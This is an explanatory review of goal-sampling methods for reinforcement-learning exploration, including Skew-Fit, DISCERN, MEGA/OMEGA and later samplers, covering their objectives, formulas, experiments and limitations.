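Skew-Fit aims to propose every state the agent can reach as a goal equally often, so it gives rarely visited states more weight when training its goal sampler. GoalGAN instead picks goals by difficulty, and any spread in the states its agent visits is a by-product. Pong and colleagues built Skew-Fit on RIG, so its image-based experiments use RIG's encoder and latent-distance reward.

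### The mutual-information objective

Let G be the commanded goal and S the state in which the episode ends. Skew-Fit aims to maximise the mutual information between them, which has two equivalent forms:

I(S; G) = H(S) − H(S | G) = H(G) − H(G | S)

Maximising the first form, H(S) − H(S | G), favours an agent that has both state coverage and control, which is what a designer would want. H(S) is the entropy of the final states over all the goals the agent pursues, so it is high when episodes end in many different places. H(S | G) is the uncertainty about the final state that remains once the goal is known, so it is low when each goal leads to a predictable result. But H(S) is hard to optimise directly, because the final states depend on the sampler, the policy and the environment.

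In the second form, H(G) is the entropy of the proposed goals and depends only on the sampler. H(G | S) is the uncertainty about the goal that remains once the agent's final state is known. It is zero if the policy always reaches its goal, since the final state then identifies the goal. One part of the program can therefore propose varied goals while any existing goal-reaching algorithm trains the policy to reach them.

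Computing H(G | S) requires a probability that the program does not know, so Pong and colleagues replace it with a guess, q(G | S). Whatever the guess, the average of log q(G | S) is never greater than −H(G | S). The policy can therefore train on the reward

r(S, G) = log q(G | S)

and push H(G | S) down as this reward rises. RIG's negative latent distance is a reward of this kind, up to a constant, if the guess is that a goal's probability falls exponentially with its distance from the final state.

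The form of the guess matters because mutual information alone does not require the agent to reach its goal. In the four-room building described earlier, the agent that always goes to the room after the commanded one scores the full 2 bits. A guess centred on the final state gives a high reward only if the agent ends near the commanded goal.

More varied goals raise the mutual information only if the policy responds to them differently. Take the agent that obeys commands A and B but goes to A when told C or D. If the sampler proposes all four rooms equally often, H(G) is 2 bits and H(G | S) is 1.19 bits, so the mutual information is 0.81 bits. If it proposes only A and B, equally often, H(G) is 1 bit and H(G | S) is 0, so the mutual information rises to 1 bit. The goal distribution that maximizes mutual information for a fixed policy (and so attains its channel capacity) can therefore be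 narrower than the uniform one. Skew-Fit still pushes towards uniform goals, which makes sense if the policy can still learn to reach the rooms it gets wrong.

### DISCERN, the forerunner

Warde-Farley, Van de Wiele and colleagues had already trained agents on this mutual information in *Unsupervised Control through Non-Parametric Discriminative Rewards* (2018). Their method, DISCERN, drops H(G) from the training objective because that term depends on neither the policy nor the learned reward. This leaves the goal sampler without an objective, so DISCERN draws each practice goal uniformly from a buffer of 1,024 past images.

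How varied the goals are then depends on which images stay in the buffer. Warde-Farley and colleagues tried two replacement rules:

- **Uniform.** At each step, with probability 1 in 1,000, the current image replaces a random entry. The buffer comes to resemble the agent's experience, so common states fill most of it.
- **Diverse.** The program considers the current image with the same probability and picks a random entry to remove. It makes the swap if the new image is further from the rest of the buffer, in pixel distance, than the old one. Otherwise it swaps only once in 1,000 times.

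The diverse rule greatly increased the buffer's coverage of states, especially early in training. Like Skew-Fit's reweighting, it favours unusual images, but it does not estimate how likely each image is.

DISCERN trains a second network to tell an episode's goal apart from four decoys drawn from the buffer, given the episode's final image. The network learns a representation in which the final state lies close to the right goal. The agent's reward is the similarity between the final state and the goal in that representation, or zero if the similarity is negative. Features the agent cannot influence do not help identify the goal, so the network learns to ignore them.

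In the Atari game Seaquest, for example, DISCERN learned to match the submarine's position in the goal image and ignored the fish. It reached a large fraction of the test goals in Seaquest and Montezuma's Revenge, while agents with three other image-based rewards did not reliably reach goals in either game. DISCERN also needed hindsight relabeling, which it applied to a quarter of its episodes. An agent with only relabeling did about as well as random actions, and one with only the learned reward did no better.

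On a task with a pole hinged to a moving cart, the agent learned to match the cart's position but not the pole's angle. The cart's position may often be enough to pick the goal out of five candidates, so the agent could score well without controlling the pole. Many goals also showed the pole in unstable positions.

### Reweighting by density

Skew-Fit restores the H(G) term. The agent cannot sample evenly from all valid images, but it does have examples of them, namely the ones it has seen. Skew-Fit repeats four steps:

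1. The program draws goals from the current goal model q_t, and the agent pursues them.
2. It collects the states that the agent visits and gives each one the weight w(s) = q_t(s)^α, where α is a negative number.
3. It resamples the states in proportion to their weights.
4. It fits the next goal model, q_{t+1}, to the resampled states in the usual way.

The weights come from importance sampling, a standard way to reweight samples from one distribution so that they represent another. If p(s) is the density of the visited states, weighting each state by 1/p(s) makes the weighted sample approximately uniform. Computing p(s) exactly would require a model of both the environment and the policy. Pong and colleagues therefore approximate it with the density under the current goal model, since the states visited should resemble the goals pursued.

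The exponent α controls the strength of the correction. Suppose the density estimate is exact in the earlier example, where 90 percent of the images show the puck in the middle of the table and 10 percent show it near an edge.

| α | Share of edge goals after one round | Entropy of the goals |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.47 bits |
| −0.5 | 25% | 0.81 bits |
| −1 | 50% | 1 bit |

At α = 0 all the weights are equal, so the model reproduces the distribution of past visits. At α = −1 the goals are spread evenly after one round. At α = −0.5 this takes several rounds. If the agent reaches every goal, the share of edge goals rises to 25, 37 and then 43 percent over the first three rounds. Setting α to −0.5 is safer than −1 when the density estimate is unreliable, because errors in the estimate change the weights less.

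Pong and colleagues set α to −1 for pushing and picking up objects, −0.5 for opening doors, and −2.5 for a simulated ant. With an exact density, −2.5 would overshoot. In the puck example, the edge share would jump to 96 percent, and the next round would swing even further back towards the middle. The setting may have worked for the ant because the learned density understated the difference between common and rare states, so a more extreme α was needed to even them out.

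Pong and colleagues resample the states because using the weights directly makes training unstable. If one image in a batch is so rare that its weight is a thousand times larger than the others', it dominates the update. With resampling, every example in the batch counts equally, and the rare image appears in more batches.

They compared the two approaches on a set of images that mostly showed a closed door. With strongly negative α, direct weighting made the variance of the updates extremely large, while resampling kept it close to that of ordinary training. On a balanced set of test images, the model trained with resampling closed about four-fifths of the gap between a model trained on the unbalanced images and one trained on balanced ones.

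Early density estimates are also poor, so in the image tasks the program trains the model without reweighting for the first 5,000 steps. The program can draw practice goals from either the model or the resampled states. Most experiments used the resampled states, which avoids RIG's problem of generating goals that could never exist. Half of the goals used in relabeling come from the same skewed distribution, so Skew-Fit changes the goals used for training as well as those proposed for practice.

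Reweighting applies only to states the agent has already visited. Coverage grows because the sampler sends the agent to rarely visited states more often, and noise in the agent's actions sometimes carries it slightly past them to new states. These new states are also rare, so they receive high weights in the next round.

### When the goals become uniform

Pong and colleagues prove that the goal distribution converges to the uniform distribution over valid states if four conditions hold:

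- **Full support.** The agent has some chance of reaching every valid state. Occasional random actions are enough if the agent can get from any state to any other.
- **Diverse results.** The states reached have at least as much entropy as the goals proposed.
- **Correlated log densities.** States with a higher log density under the goal model also tend to have a higher log density among the states reached. The model does not have to be exact.
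- **Continuity.** A small change in the goal distribution causes only a small change in the states reached and in the next model.

The proof also assumes an unlimited number of samples. The correlation condition guarantees that some negative α, possibly very close to zero, gives the resampled states more entropy than the states reached. Entropy has a maximum, so if it rises in every round until the distribution is uniform, it must converge. Continuity rules out convergence to a value below the maximum. In the simpler case where the goal model exactly matches the states reached, a separate proof covers every α from −1 up to, but not including, 0.

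The continuity condition is stricter than it sounds, because the general proof defines the distance between two distributions as their difference in entropy. Suppose one agent spends 77 percent of its time in one room and 11.5 percent in each of two others, while another splits its time almost evenly between two rooms and enters the third once in a million visits. Both distributions have an entropy of about 1 bit, so the distance between them is close to zero. But one round with α = −0.5 raises the entropy of the first to 1.42 bits and that of the second to only 1.01. The separate proof for the simpler case does not need this condition.

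The condition about diverse results can fail if the policy ignores its goals. Suppose the sampler proposes rooms A and B equally often, but the agent ends in A 99 percent of the time whatever the goal. The goals then have 1 bit of entropy, while the final rooms have 0.08 bits. With α = −1, a model that assigns both rooms equal probability also gives them equal weights, so the next model learns the 99-to-1 split. The round after that makes the goals even again, and the cycle repeats while the agent still almost always ends in A. Pong and colleagues acknowledge that without this condition, a policy could stay in a single state however diverse its goals.

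A policy that ended in each room equally often at random would satisfy the condition, even though it had no control over which room it reached. The convergence result therefore concerns how evenly the goals are spread, and the goal-reaching algorithm must still train the policy to reach them.

### The experiments

The first experiment isolated the sampler by using a nearly perfect policy. A simulated agent started in one of four connected rooms and moved almost exactly to each goal it was given. The error had a standard deviation of 0.06 units in a world 11 units wide, so the agent could not discover the other rooms by accident. In nine runs, Skew-Fit quickly learned a nearly uniform distribution over all four rooms. With α = 0, the goals stayed mostly near the start.

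In the next experiment, a simulated four-legged ant had to learn to walk while exploring a labyrinth. Its goals were positions on the floor, and its reward was the negative distance to the goal. Pong and colleagues compared Skew-Fit with HER's relabeling, GoalGAN's sampler, DISCERN's goal buffer, a method that replays rare experience more often, and a bonus for visiting new states. All agents learned with SAC.

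Over six runs, only Skew-Fit made significant progress. The other samplers mostly set goals close to the start, and the novelty bonus outweighed the reward for reaching goals. Replaying rare experience also failed, which supports the view that changing the training goals alone does little for exploration. The GoalGAN result is less informative about the original method, because this version used its sampler with a different learning algorithm and a distance-based reward. Skew-Fit did less well in the mazes that Pitis and colleagues later used.

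Three simulated tasks required a robot arm to open a door, push a puck or pick up an object using only camera images. The researchers tested each agent on a set of goals spread uniformly over the valid states. The agent had no access to this set during training. Over six runs per task, Skew-Fit learned faster than all the comparison methods and ended closer to its goals. Setting α to −1 gave better results than 0 on every task, roughly halving the final distance to the goal in the pushing task, but −1 was not always the best setting.

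This may be because Skew-Fit made the goals more varied. Without reweighting, RIG's model mostly generated goals showing a closed door, a puck at its starting position and an object in one fixed place. With Skew-Fit, it generated goals with a range of door angles and puck positions, and with objects both on the ground and in the air.

With most comparison methods, the arm lifted the object hardly more often after the first 100,000 training steps. Only Skew-Fit's pickup rate increased significantly. Once the arm had lifted the object a few times, Skew-Fit gave the rare images of those lifts more weight, so it proposed lifting as a goal more often.

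These image experiments do not show how much of the gain came from the proposed goals, because reweighting also changed the relabeled goals and the images used to train the encoder. RIG was at a disadvantage here too. Pong and colleagues say the original version trained its image model in advance on images sampled uniformly from the state space, and they removed that step so that every method had to find its own images.

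In the last experiment, a physical Sawyer arm learned to open a door without user-supplied goals during training. The researchers tested the policies on five goals after every seven and a half minutes of practice and judged success by the final door angle. The Skew-Fit agent occasionally opened the door after three hours and was nearly perfect after five and a half. Plain RIG began to open it only after five hours. The paper reports a final success rate of 95 percent for Skew-Fit, but it describes only one agent per method, so the difference in timing could partly reflect chance. The arm and the door stayed where they were between episodes, so an agent that opened the door could begin its next attempt with the door already open.

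### Maximising state entropy without goals

An agent can also pursue coverage without any goals. Hazan, Kakade and colleagues (2018), in *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration*, maximise the entropy of the states an agent visits, counting the whole episode instead of only the final state. Their method builds up a collection of policies:

1. Estimate how often the current collection visits each state.
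2. Define a reward that is higher for rarely visited states.
3. Train a new policy to maximise this reward.
4. Add the new policy to the collection with a small probability of selection, and scale down the others.

At the start of each episode, the agent picks one policy at random according to these probabilities and follows it throughout. This helps because mixing two policies' actions at every step can spread visits less evenly than picking one policy for each episode. Hazan and colleagues prove that the method gets close to the maximum entropy if it can train a near-optimal policy for each reward and estimate the visits accurately. They also prove that the data and computation required stay manageable when the states are few enough to list.

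The experiments were small demonstrations on a car in a valley, a pendulum and a simulated ant. In each, the entropy of the visited states rose steadily. As the collection grew, the ant reached more distinct positions in the same amount of time, on average over 20 runs.

Pong and colleagues explore with goals mainly because a policy trained only to maximise state entropy can do nothing else, so a user cannot tell it where to go. A goal-reaching policy can carry out new tasks as soon as training ends. They add that agents rewarded for novelty tend to forget how to reach a state once it is no longer new. This applies less to Hazan and colleagues' method, which keeps its older policies, but the method has no way to identify which policy would reach a requested state.

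Kanu, Dessalene and colleagues (2020) give an example of such reuse in *Following Instructions by Imagining and Reaching Visual Goals*. They first trained a policy for a simulated robot arm to reach image goals, using Skew-Fit for exploration. They then trained a second policy to turn instructions such as "move blue puck North" into goals for the first policy. Over three runs, the two policies together arranged pucks more accurately than three comparison agents, two of which received the true object positions.

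The argument for exploring with goals is weaker if exploration only serves to collect data, because an off-policy algorithm can relabel a goal-free explorer's experience and train a goal-reaching policy on it. Castanet and colleagues note that methods with a separate exploration policy often struggle with images or random environments, partly because densities are hard to estimate there. Skew-Fit also depends on a density estimate, so this difficulty does not clearly favour it over those methods. One advantage of exploring with goals is that the agent practises the task it will later face, so its data include its own failures at that task.

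Pong and colleagues' experiments do not settle the question either. To compare their method with Hazan and colleagues', they added a bonus for rare states to the goal-reaching reward and trained a single policy on the sum. All six bonus sizes they tried on the door task performed poorly. This suggests that the bonus interfered with goal-reaching, but the experiment did not test Hazan and colleagues' original collection of policies.

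### Later tests and successors

Skew-Fit does not always improve on RIG. In the comparison by Nguyen and colleagues, it came closer to its goals than RIG did on only two of the three tasks.

Castanet and colleagues, whose DRAG method also reweights images, connect Skew-Fit to distributionally robust optimisation. This technique prepares a model for data that differ from its training set. An adversary reweights the training examples to make the model's loss as large as possible, with a penalty of strength λ for departing from the original data. The model then trains on the reweighted examples. The adversary's best weights are proportional to exp(loss / λ). For a model of images, the loss is −log q(x), so the weights become

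exp(−log q(x) / λ) = q(x)^(−1/λ)

which is Skew-Fit's formula with α = −1/λ. A weak penalty corresponds to a strongly negative α, and a very strong one to α near 0.

The same analysis may explain why Skew-Fit can be unstable. A slight change in the model's output can change a weight abruptly, and similar images need not receive similar weights. DRAG's separate weighting network makes the weights vary more smoothly. Castanet and colleagues found that goals drawn from the resulting model's prior were varied enough without a further exploration rule, so they could select goals of intermediate difficulty.

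A more basic criticism is that a rare state may be rare because the agent can't get there. *SUN* (Yang, Mustafin and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two isolated rooms. Each episode starts in one of them, and the agent can't cross to the other. Suppose the rooms are the same size and 90 percent of episodes start in the first. With an exact density and α = −1, Skew-Fit would propose goals in each room equally often, so half of all episodes would have an impossible goal. Even a perfect policy would fail the condition about diverse results, because the room where an episode ends would have only 0.47 bits of entropy, while the room containing the goal would have 1 bit.

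SUN gives each candidate goal a score that depends on the agent's current state:

score(g | s) = V(s, g) / n(g)

Here n(g) is the number of visits to the goal or its close neighbours, and V(s, g) is a learned estimate of how easily the agent can reach g from s. V is close to 1 for a nearby goal and shrinks as the number of steps to the goal grows. It is 0 for an unreachable goal, which therefore scores 0 however rare it is. With a discount factor of 0.99, a goal 10 steps away with 50 past visits scores 0.018, and a goal 100 steps away with 5 visits scores 0.073. The agent pursues the candidate with the highest score, and picks a new goal if V drops below its value when the goal was chosen.

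Yang and colleagues report that SUN consistently outperformed two other methods that balance novelty against reachability. Their tests included gridworlds they designed with traps and one-way passages, which suit a method that checks whether a goal is reachable. SUN's weak point is probably the estimate V, because the agent has the least experience with the rarest goals. If V is too low for a new but reachable goal, the sampler will pass over it.

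## Goals at the edge of what has been reached (MEGA and OMEGA)

When an agent proposes everything it has reached equally often, as Skew-Fit aims to, most of its goals lie well inside the region it has already explored. If the reached states fill a disc, the outer tenth of the radius holds only 19 percent of the area, so about four goals in five lie where the agent is unlikely to discover anything. MEGA, a sampler that Pitis and colleagues introduced in 2020, instead proposes the rarest of the goals already achieved. If the designer knows the desired goals, an extension called OMEGA gradually switches to them.

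### Why matching the desired goals fails at first

What an ideal off-policy agent learns depends only on the contents of its replay buffer. Pitis and colleagues say they have no precise account of which contents are useful. They assume that the buffer becomes more useful for a goal each time the agent achieves it, because every successful attempt at a goal passes through that goal. The success of HER's "future" labels supports this assumption, as does the benefit other researchers found from adding expert demonstrations to the buffer.

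On this view, the distribution p_a of all goals achieved so far should come to resemble the distribution p_d of desired goals. The agent should therefore minimise the KL divergence D(p_d ‖ p_a), which is the average of log [ p_d(g) / p_a(g) ] over goals g drawn from p_d.

If the agent has never achieved some desired goal g, then p_a(g) is 0 and the divergence is infinite. Suppose the desired goals all lie in room D, and the agent has only been in room A. The divergence stays infinite when the agent discovers room B and then room C, even if the only way into D is through C. The objective doesn't reflect this progress, so it can't guide the choice of goals.

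Swapping the two distributions doesn't help, because D(p_a ‖ p_d) is infinite whenever the agent has achieved a goal outside the desired set, and in these tasks every episode starts outside it.

The agent therefore needs another objective until its achieved goals overlap with the desired ones. Dead ends make straight-line distance to the desired goals a misleading guide to direction, so Pitis and colleagues argue that the agent should expand in every direction as fast as possible, much as a breadth-first search examines all nearby places before more distant ones. MEGA does this by maximising H(p_a), the entropy of the goals achieved so far.

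Skew-Fit's objective includes the entropy of the proposed goals, whereas MEGA uses proposed goals only to even out the distribution of goals achieved so far. The proposals can be as lopsided as that requires. If the agent has ended a thousand episodes in room A and ten in room B, it should now go to B almost every time.

### Returning to the desired goals

OMEGA combines the two objectives. It first approximates the MEGA objective as another matching problem, in which the target is U, the uniform distribution over every goal achieved at least once. It then mixes this target with the desired goals:

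p_α = α p_d + (1 − α) U

The weight α depends on how well the achieved goals cover the desired ones:

α = 1 / max( b + D(p_d ‖ p_a), 1 )

At the start of each episode, OMEGA proposes a desired goal with probability α and a MEGA goal otherwise. With b = −3, as in the experiments, α changes as follows.

| D(p_d ‖ p_a) | Share of desired goals |
|---|---|
| Infinite | 0% |
| 13 | 10% |
| 5 | 50% |
| 4 or less | 100% |

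The buffer keeps all the early episodes near the starting point, so the achieved goals may never match the desired ones exactly. The constant b allows for this mismatch. With b = 1, the share would reach 100 percent only if the divergence fell to zero.

The program estimates p_a with a kernel density estimator, which sums small Gaussian bumps centered on 10,000 past goals. This estimate is never exactly zero, so in practice the divergence starts out very large instead of infinite.

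### How much entropy a goal adds

To raise the entropy of the achieved goals quickly, the sampler has to predict what the agent will achieve when it pursues a given goal. Let q(g′ | g) be the probability that the agent achieves g′ while pursuing g. If the buffer holds N achieved goals and η = 1/N, the gain from adding one more instance of g′ is

ΔH(g′) = p log p − (p + η) log(p + η), where p = p_a(g′)

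This leaves out constants that are the same for every goal. As the buffer grows, the gain divided by η approaches −log p − 1, so rarer outcomes add more entropy. The best goal to pursue is therefore the one that maximises the average of −log p_a(g′) over its possible outcomes. Pitis and colleagues write this average as

D( q(g′ | g) ‖ p_a ) + H( q(g′ | g) )

The divergence is large when the outcomes differ from past experience, and the entropy is large when they are varied.

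Learning q well enough to use this formula is difficult, because by the time the agent has pursued a rare goal often enough to predict the outcome, the goal is no longer rare. MEGA avoids this problem by assuming that the agent achieves exactly the goal it pursues. The formula then reduces to −log p_a(g), and the best choice is the goal with the lowest density.

The assumption can change which goal scores highest. Suppose 90 percent of the achieved goals are in room A, 9 percent in B and 1 percent in C. If the agent always reaches its goal, pursuing C scores 6.6 bits, B scores 3.5 and A scores 0.15. But if the agent reaches C only 20 percent of the time and otherwise ends up in A, pursuing C scores 1.5 bits. The lowest-density rule would still choose C, although B scores more than twice as high. The agent would have to reach C slightly more than half of the time for C to score higher than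 B.

The shortcut worked well in a simple test where the agent usually landed on or near its goal. Pitis and colleagues placed 101 goals in a row and started the agent in the middle. The agent landed on its goal 40 percent of the time, one place to the left or right 20 percent of the time each, and two places to the left or right 10 percent each. Over 50 trials, the lowest-density rule raised the entropy almost as fast as an oracle that knew these probabilities. Copying past visits and sampling evenly were both much slower.

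Even sampling expands the range slowly. Once the agent has reached 41 neighbouring goals, it has about a 2 percent chance of landing somewhere new if it pursues an evenly sampled goal, compared with 30 percent if it pursues one of the two outermost goals. The lowest-density rule sometimes selects interior goals for many episodes, which evens out the density there. The oracle expanded the range more steadily.

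The researchers also tried learning q in PointMaze, one of their main test environments. The agent needed slightly fewer steps to reach 95 percent success than with the shortcut, but training took three times as long. Entropy was also lower early on, when the learned model had little data. The researchers used the shortcut in their other experiments.

### The sampler in practice

For each episode, MEGA takes four steps:

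1. It draws 100 candidates at random from the goals the agent has already achieved.
2. It discards candidates that the Q-function rates as out of reach.
3. It picks the remaining candidate with the lowest estimated density.
4. The agent pursues that goal, then acts more randomly after reaching it.

Drawing candidates from the buffer makes the rule less extreme. A region that accounts for one in a thousand achieved goals supplies a candidate in only about 10 percent of draws, so a single rare event will not dominate practice.

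The filter in step 2 adjusts to the agent's ability. With a reward of −1 per step, a goal's Q-value is roughly minus the number of steps needed to reach it. At first, the program discards goals with Q-values below −3. If the agent has reached more than 70 percent of its practice goals over the last ten episodes, the program lowers this cutoff by 1 to admit harder goals. If the agent has reached less than 30 percent, the program raises the cutoff by 1. The filter adds a loose form of GoalGAN's difficulty rule to a density-based sampler. In most cases the filter made no difference. It slightly slowed learning in PointMaze but sometimes kept training from breaking down in harder tasks.

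Step 4 follows Go-Explore (Ecoffet et al., 2019), which returns to a promising state before exploring from it. The MEGA agent starts each episode with a 10 percent chance of taking a random action at each step. This chance rises by 10 percentage points each time the agent reaches its goal, until its actions are completely random. In an ant maze, the agent travelled fairly directly to its goal and then wandered around it, filling in the sparsely visited area.

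The extra random actions matter because the proposed goals are always places the agent has been before. Without these actions, MEGA learned much more slowly in PointMaze and sometimes failed to solve the block-stacking task.

### The comparison of samplers

Pitis and colleagues compared seven ways of choosing goals on the same base agent, a DDPG learner with hindsight relabeling. The agents that proposed past goals drew candidates from the same kind of buffer, and all seven agents explored more randomly after reaching a goal. Apart from HER, the comparison samplers were simplified versions of earlier methods.

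| Sampler | Goal it proposes | Earlier method it resembles |
|---|---|---|
| HER | A desired goal | HER |
| Achieved | A random candidate | RIG |
| Diverse | A candidate drawn with probability proportional to 1/density | DISCERN, Skew-Fit |
| GoalDisc | The candidate with predicted success closest to 50% | GoalGAN |
| MinQ | The candidate with the lowest Q-value | Selection by distance |
| MEGA | The candidate with the lowest density | None |
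| OMEGA | A MEGA goal at first, then desired goals | None |

In all four test tasks, the desired goals lay far from anything an untrained agent would achieve:

| Task | What the agent must do | Steps per episode |
|---|---|---|
| PointMaze | Move a point from the bottom left of a branching maze to the top right, without seeing the walls | 50 |
| AntMaze | Walk a four-legged robot to the other end of a U-shaped corridor | 500 |
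| FetchPickAndPlace (hard) | Lift a box to a position 20 to 45 cm above the table and hold it there | 50 |
| FetchStack2 | Move two blocks to a new place and leave one on top of the other | 50 |

MEGA and OMEGA solved all four tasks and needed the least experience, while HER solved none. In PointMaze, no run of any comparison agent had meaningful success within a million steps. In AntMaze, only GoalDisc matched MEGA and OMEGA. Pitis and colleagues believe theirs was the first agent to solve this version of block stacking without demonstrations or a hand-designed sequence of tasks.

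The entropy measurements suggest why. In both mazes, MEGA and OMEGA raised the entropy of achieved goals much faster than most other samplers, and they began to reach the desired goals at about the time the entropy peaked. OMEGA's entropy then fell because episodes aimed at the desired goals made up a growing share of the buffer. GoalDisc also raised entropy quickly in AntMaze, probably because of the corridor's shape.

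In maps of the PointMaze goals, MEGA's goals spread outwards from the start in all directions, like a breadth-first search, while those of GoalDisc and MinQ went deep in certain directions, more like a depth-first search. The Achieved sampler kept choosing goals near the start, which made states there even more common in the buffer. The Diverse sampler covered the area already reached evenly but expanded it slowly, because most of its goals came from the interior.

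Every sampler used the same base agent, so this comparison is better evidence about goal selection than most comparisons between published methods. It still favours MEGA in one respect, because the researchers tuned the shared training settings on a MEGA agent in PointMaze, although they also tuned GoalDisc's success predictor separately. The number of runs was also small, reported as three per method in the caption to the main results and five in an appendix. The gap in PointMaze is probably too large to be explained by tuning, but small differences between the samplers may not mean much.

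### Comparisons with other papers

Pitis and colleagues also compare their results with published figures for Sibling Rivalry, a 2019 method that uses a shaped reward to help agents learn sparse-reward tasks. In PointMaze, Sibling Rivalry needed about 7.5 million steps to reach 90 percent success. MEGA reached the desired area after about 2,000 episodes, or 100,000 steps. In AntMaze, Sibling Rivalry needed about 25 million steps, roughly ten times as many as MEGA.

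They call these results directly comparable because the mazes are identical. But Sibling Rivalry used PPO, an on-policy algorithm, while MEGA used DDPG with hindsight relabeling. The ratios therefore measure the combined effect of the learning algorithm, the relabeling and the sampler.

The comparison with GoalGAN shows how much the learner can contribute. In the original GoalGAN study, the best agent reached an average goal success of 71 percent in a small ant maze after about 175 million steps. MEGA solved a maze of the same size more than 1,000 times faster, but so did the HER agent, which practised on goals from all over the maze. Pitis and colleagues acknowledge that this result reflects off-policy learning and relabeling more than MEGA. In the larger AntMaze, GoalDisc took about as long as MEGA when both used the same learner.

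### Why even sampling worked in Skew-Fit's labyrinth

Sampling goals evenly performed poorly in these tests, yet Pong and colleagues had found that only Skew-Fit, which aims to sample this way, made significant progress in their ant labyrinth. The two results are compatible because the labyrinth experiment did not include a lowest-density sampler. Skew-Fit beat methods whose goals mostly stayed near the start. Even sampling can outperform those methods and still be slower than choosing goals at the edge.

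Another difference is that Pong and colleagues used SAC with a distance-based reward, while the MEGA experiments used DDPG with a sparse reward.

The strength of the reweighting may also matter. The Diverse sampler corresponds to Skew-Fit with α = −1, which samples states evenly, but the labyrinth agent used α = −2.5. With an exact density estimate, a state half as common as another would then become a goal 2.8 times as often. This moves Skew-Fit some way towards MEGA, though by less if the learned density understated the differences between states. In both cases, the researchers who ran the comparison had designed the winning method. A neutral comparison would have to tune α for each task.

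### Rare goals that the agent cannot repeat

In FetchStack2, the MEGA agent's performance began to break down after about 5 million steps. The table has no walls, and the agent sometimes knocked a block onto the floor. The block's new position went into the buffer as an achieved goal. Few blocks had landed there, so the position had low density, and MEGA began to propose goals off the table that were very hard to achieve again.

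The breakdown happens because the method assumes that the agent achieves the goal it pursues. The agent can easily knock a block off the table, but it struggles to get the block to a particular spot on the floor. Repeatedly failing at such a goal doesn't make it any less rare, so the sampler is still likely to select it. The Q-value filter is supposed to remove these goals, but the Q-function is trained on little data about them and may estimate their values inaccurately. OMEGA avoided the breakdown because it had moved on to the desired goals by then.

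Pitis and colleagues add that an unconstrained agent that sets its own goals may set unsafe ones. I think the selection rule makes this a real possibility, because a physical robot's rarest recorded outcomes are likely to include its accidents. A reachability filter would exclude accidents that the robot finds hard to repeat, but some are very easy to repeat.

Stricter filtering can reduce coverage. In *Strict Subgoal Execution* (2025), a high-level policy sets intermediate goals and learns to avoid those that led to failure. According to the paper, the agent can then avoid whole regions where it has failed, so the method adds a separate exploration policy that targets low-density parts of the goal space.

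Castanet and colleagues make the related criticism that MEGA records which goals the agent achieved but not which goal it was pursuing at the time. MEGA therefore rarely proposes a place that the agent often passes through, even if the agent can't stop there on command. Forgetting is also possible, because nothing in MEGA's selection rule sends the agent back to a common goal that the policy can no longer reach. Their own sampler, SVGG, avoids both problems by selecting goals based on predicted success. It can also propose valid goals that are not in the buffer.

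MEGA's choice of goals also depends on the coordinates the designer uses to describe them. If a change of coordinates doubles the length of one corridor in the goal space, the same visits spread over twice the distance and their density halves. MEGA would then send the agent there more often, although nothing in the environment had changed. The four test tasks avoided this problem because their goals were simple positions in two to six dimensions. Pitis and colleagues think this was a major reason for MEGA's success and leave learned goal spaces, such as RIG's image codes, to future work.

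### Planning beyond the goal

One way to drop the assumption that the agent reaches its goal is to predict where it will actually end up. The method in *Planning Goals for Exploration* (2023), called PEG, does this with a world model, a learned simulator of the environment. As *Learning World Models for Unconstrained Goal Navigation* (2024) sets it out, PEG gives each candidate goal the score

P(g) = average of V_E(s_T)

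Here s_T is the state where the simulated agent ends up when it pursues g, and V_E estimates that state's value as a starting point for exploration. A goal can therefore score well even if the agent never reaches it, as long as the attempt ends somewhere useful for exploration. MEGA selects goals by density alone, without accounting for what the agent could discover from them.

*Planning Goals for Exploration* reports that PEG outperformed MEGA and Skew-Fit on every task in the paper. In one maze, PEG proposed many more goals in an unexplored corner than MEGA did, although their buffers held similar experience. PEG sometimes proposed physically impossible goals, such as positions inside a wall, but these disappeared as the world model and policy improved.

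*Learning from Demonstrations via Capability-Aware Goal Sampling* (2026) also trains its policy in a world model, but it takes its goals from recorded demonstrations. It matches these goals to the agent's current ability and explores in the style of Go-Explore. Goals from demonstrations are known to be possible, which should make the off-table problem less likely, but someone has to supply the demonstrations.

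### MEGA against newer samplers

MEGA's preference for the very rarest goals may matter less in small, discrete worlds. *Search Inspired Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Sotirchos, Ajanović and Kober, 2026) introduces SIERL, which also sends the agent to the frontier but chooses goals more cautiously. It discards state–action pairs that are too familiar or too new, then favours the better-practised ones among the rest. It also considers the estimated cost of reaching each candidate from the start and of continuing to the main goal. Once the agent reaches its frontier goal, it heads for the main goal.

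In a grid world with nine rooms, locked doors and keys, the researchers imitated MEGA by changing SIERL's settings so that it preferred the least visited pairs and ignored path costs. The imitation performed about as well as SIERL, though its success at the main goal was slightly noisier. It is hard to judge how closely it reproduced MEGA, because ignoring path costs in the main text's formula would give every candidate the same score, although the published pseudocode appears to avoid this.

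A separate test in a nine-room world compared SIERL's frontier goals with a reward for novelty. The agent with the novelty reward explored widely at first, but its visits soon concentrated on the shortest path to the main goal. SIERL's coverage kept growing after it first reached the main goal, and it reached randomly chosen goals much more often than the agent with the novelty reward.

When only one distant goal matters, expanding in every direction becomes wasteful. If each dimension of a goal space has ten distinguishable positions, there are 100 combinations in two dimensions and a million in six. Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2025), in *DISCOVER*, propose a sampler that considers the target from the beginning. It chooses the past goal g with the highest value of

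α [ V(s₀, g) + β σ(s₀, g) ] + (1 − α) [ V(g, g*) + β σ(g, g*) ]

V is the average estimate from six value networks, σ is how much they disagree, s₀ is the starting state and g* is the target. V(s₀, g) favours goals the agent can reach, and σ(s₀, g) favours goals whose value is still uncertain, which tend to lie at the frontier. V(g, g*) favours goals from which the target seems close. The experiments also used σ(s₀, g) in place of σ(g, g*), which had made no clear difference. The program adjusts α so that the agent reaches about half of its practice goals, close to the rate that MEGA's filter produced in the robot-arm tasks.

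Under simplifying assumptions, including value functions that are linear in known features, Diaz-Bone and colleagues prove that the number of episodes needed grows with the distance to the target and does not depend on the volume of the goal space. Neural networks don't satisfy these assumptions, but the experiments show a similar pattern. Over ten runs per method, DISCOVER learned faster than MEGA, uniform sampling and HER in point mazes, ant mazes and tasks where a robot arm moved a cube. Undirected samplers eventually solved the two-dimensional point maze but consistently failed above three dimensions, while DISCOVER solved mazes with up to six. A rough direction can be enough. In a related test that measured direction by straight-line distance, the agent still solved mazes that undirected samplers could not, even after the researchers added substantial noise to the target's position.

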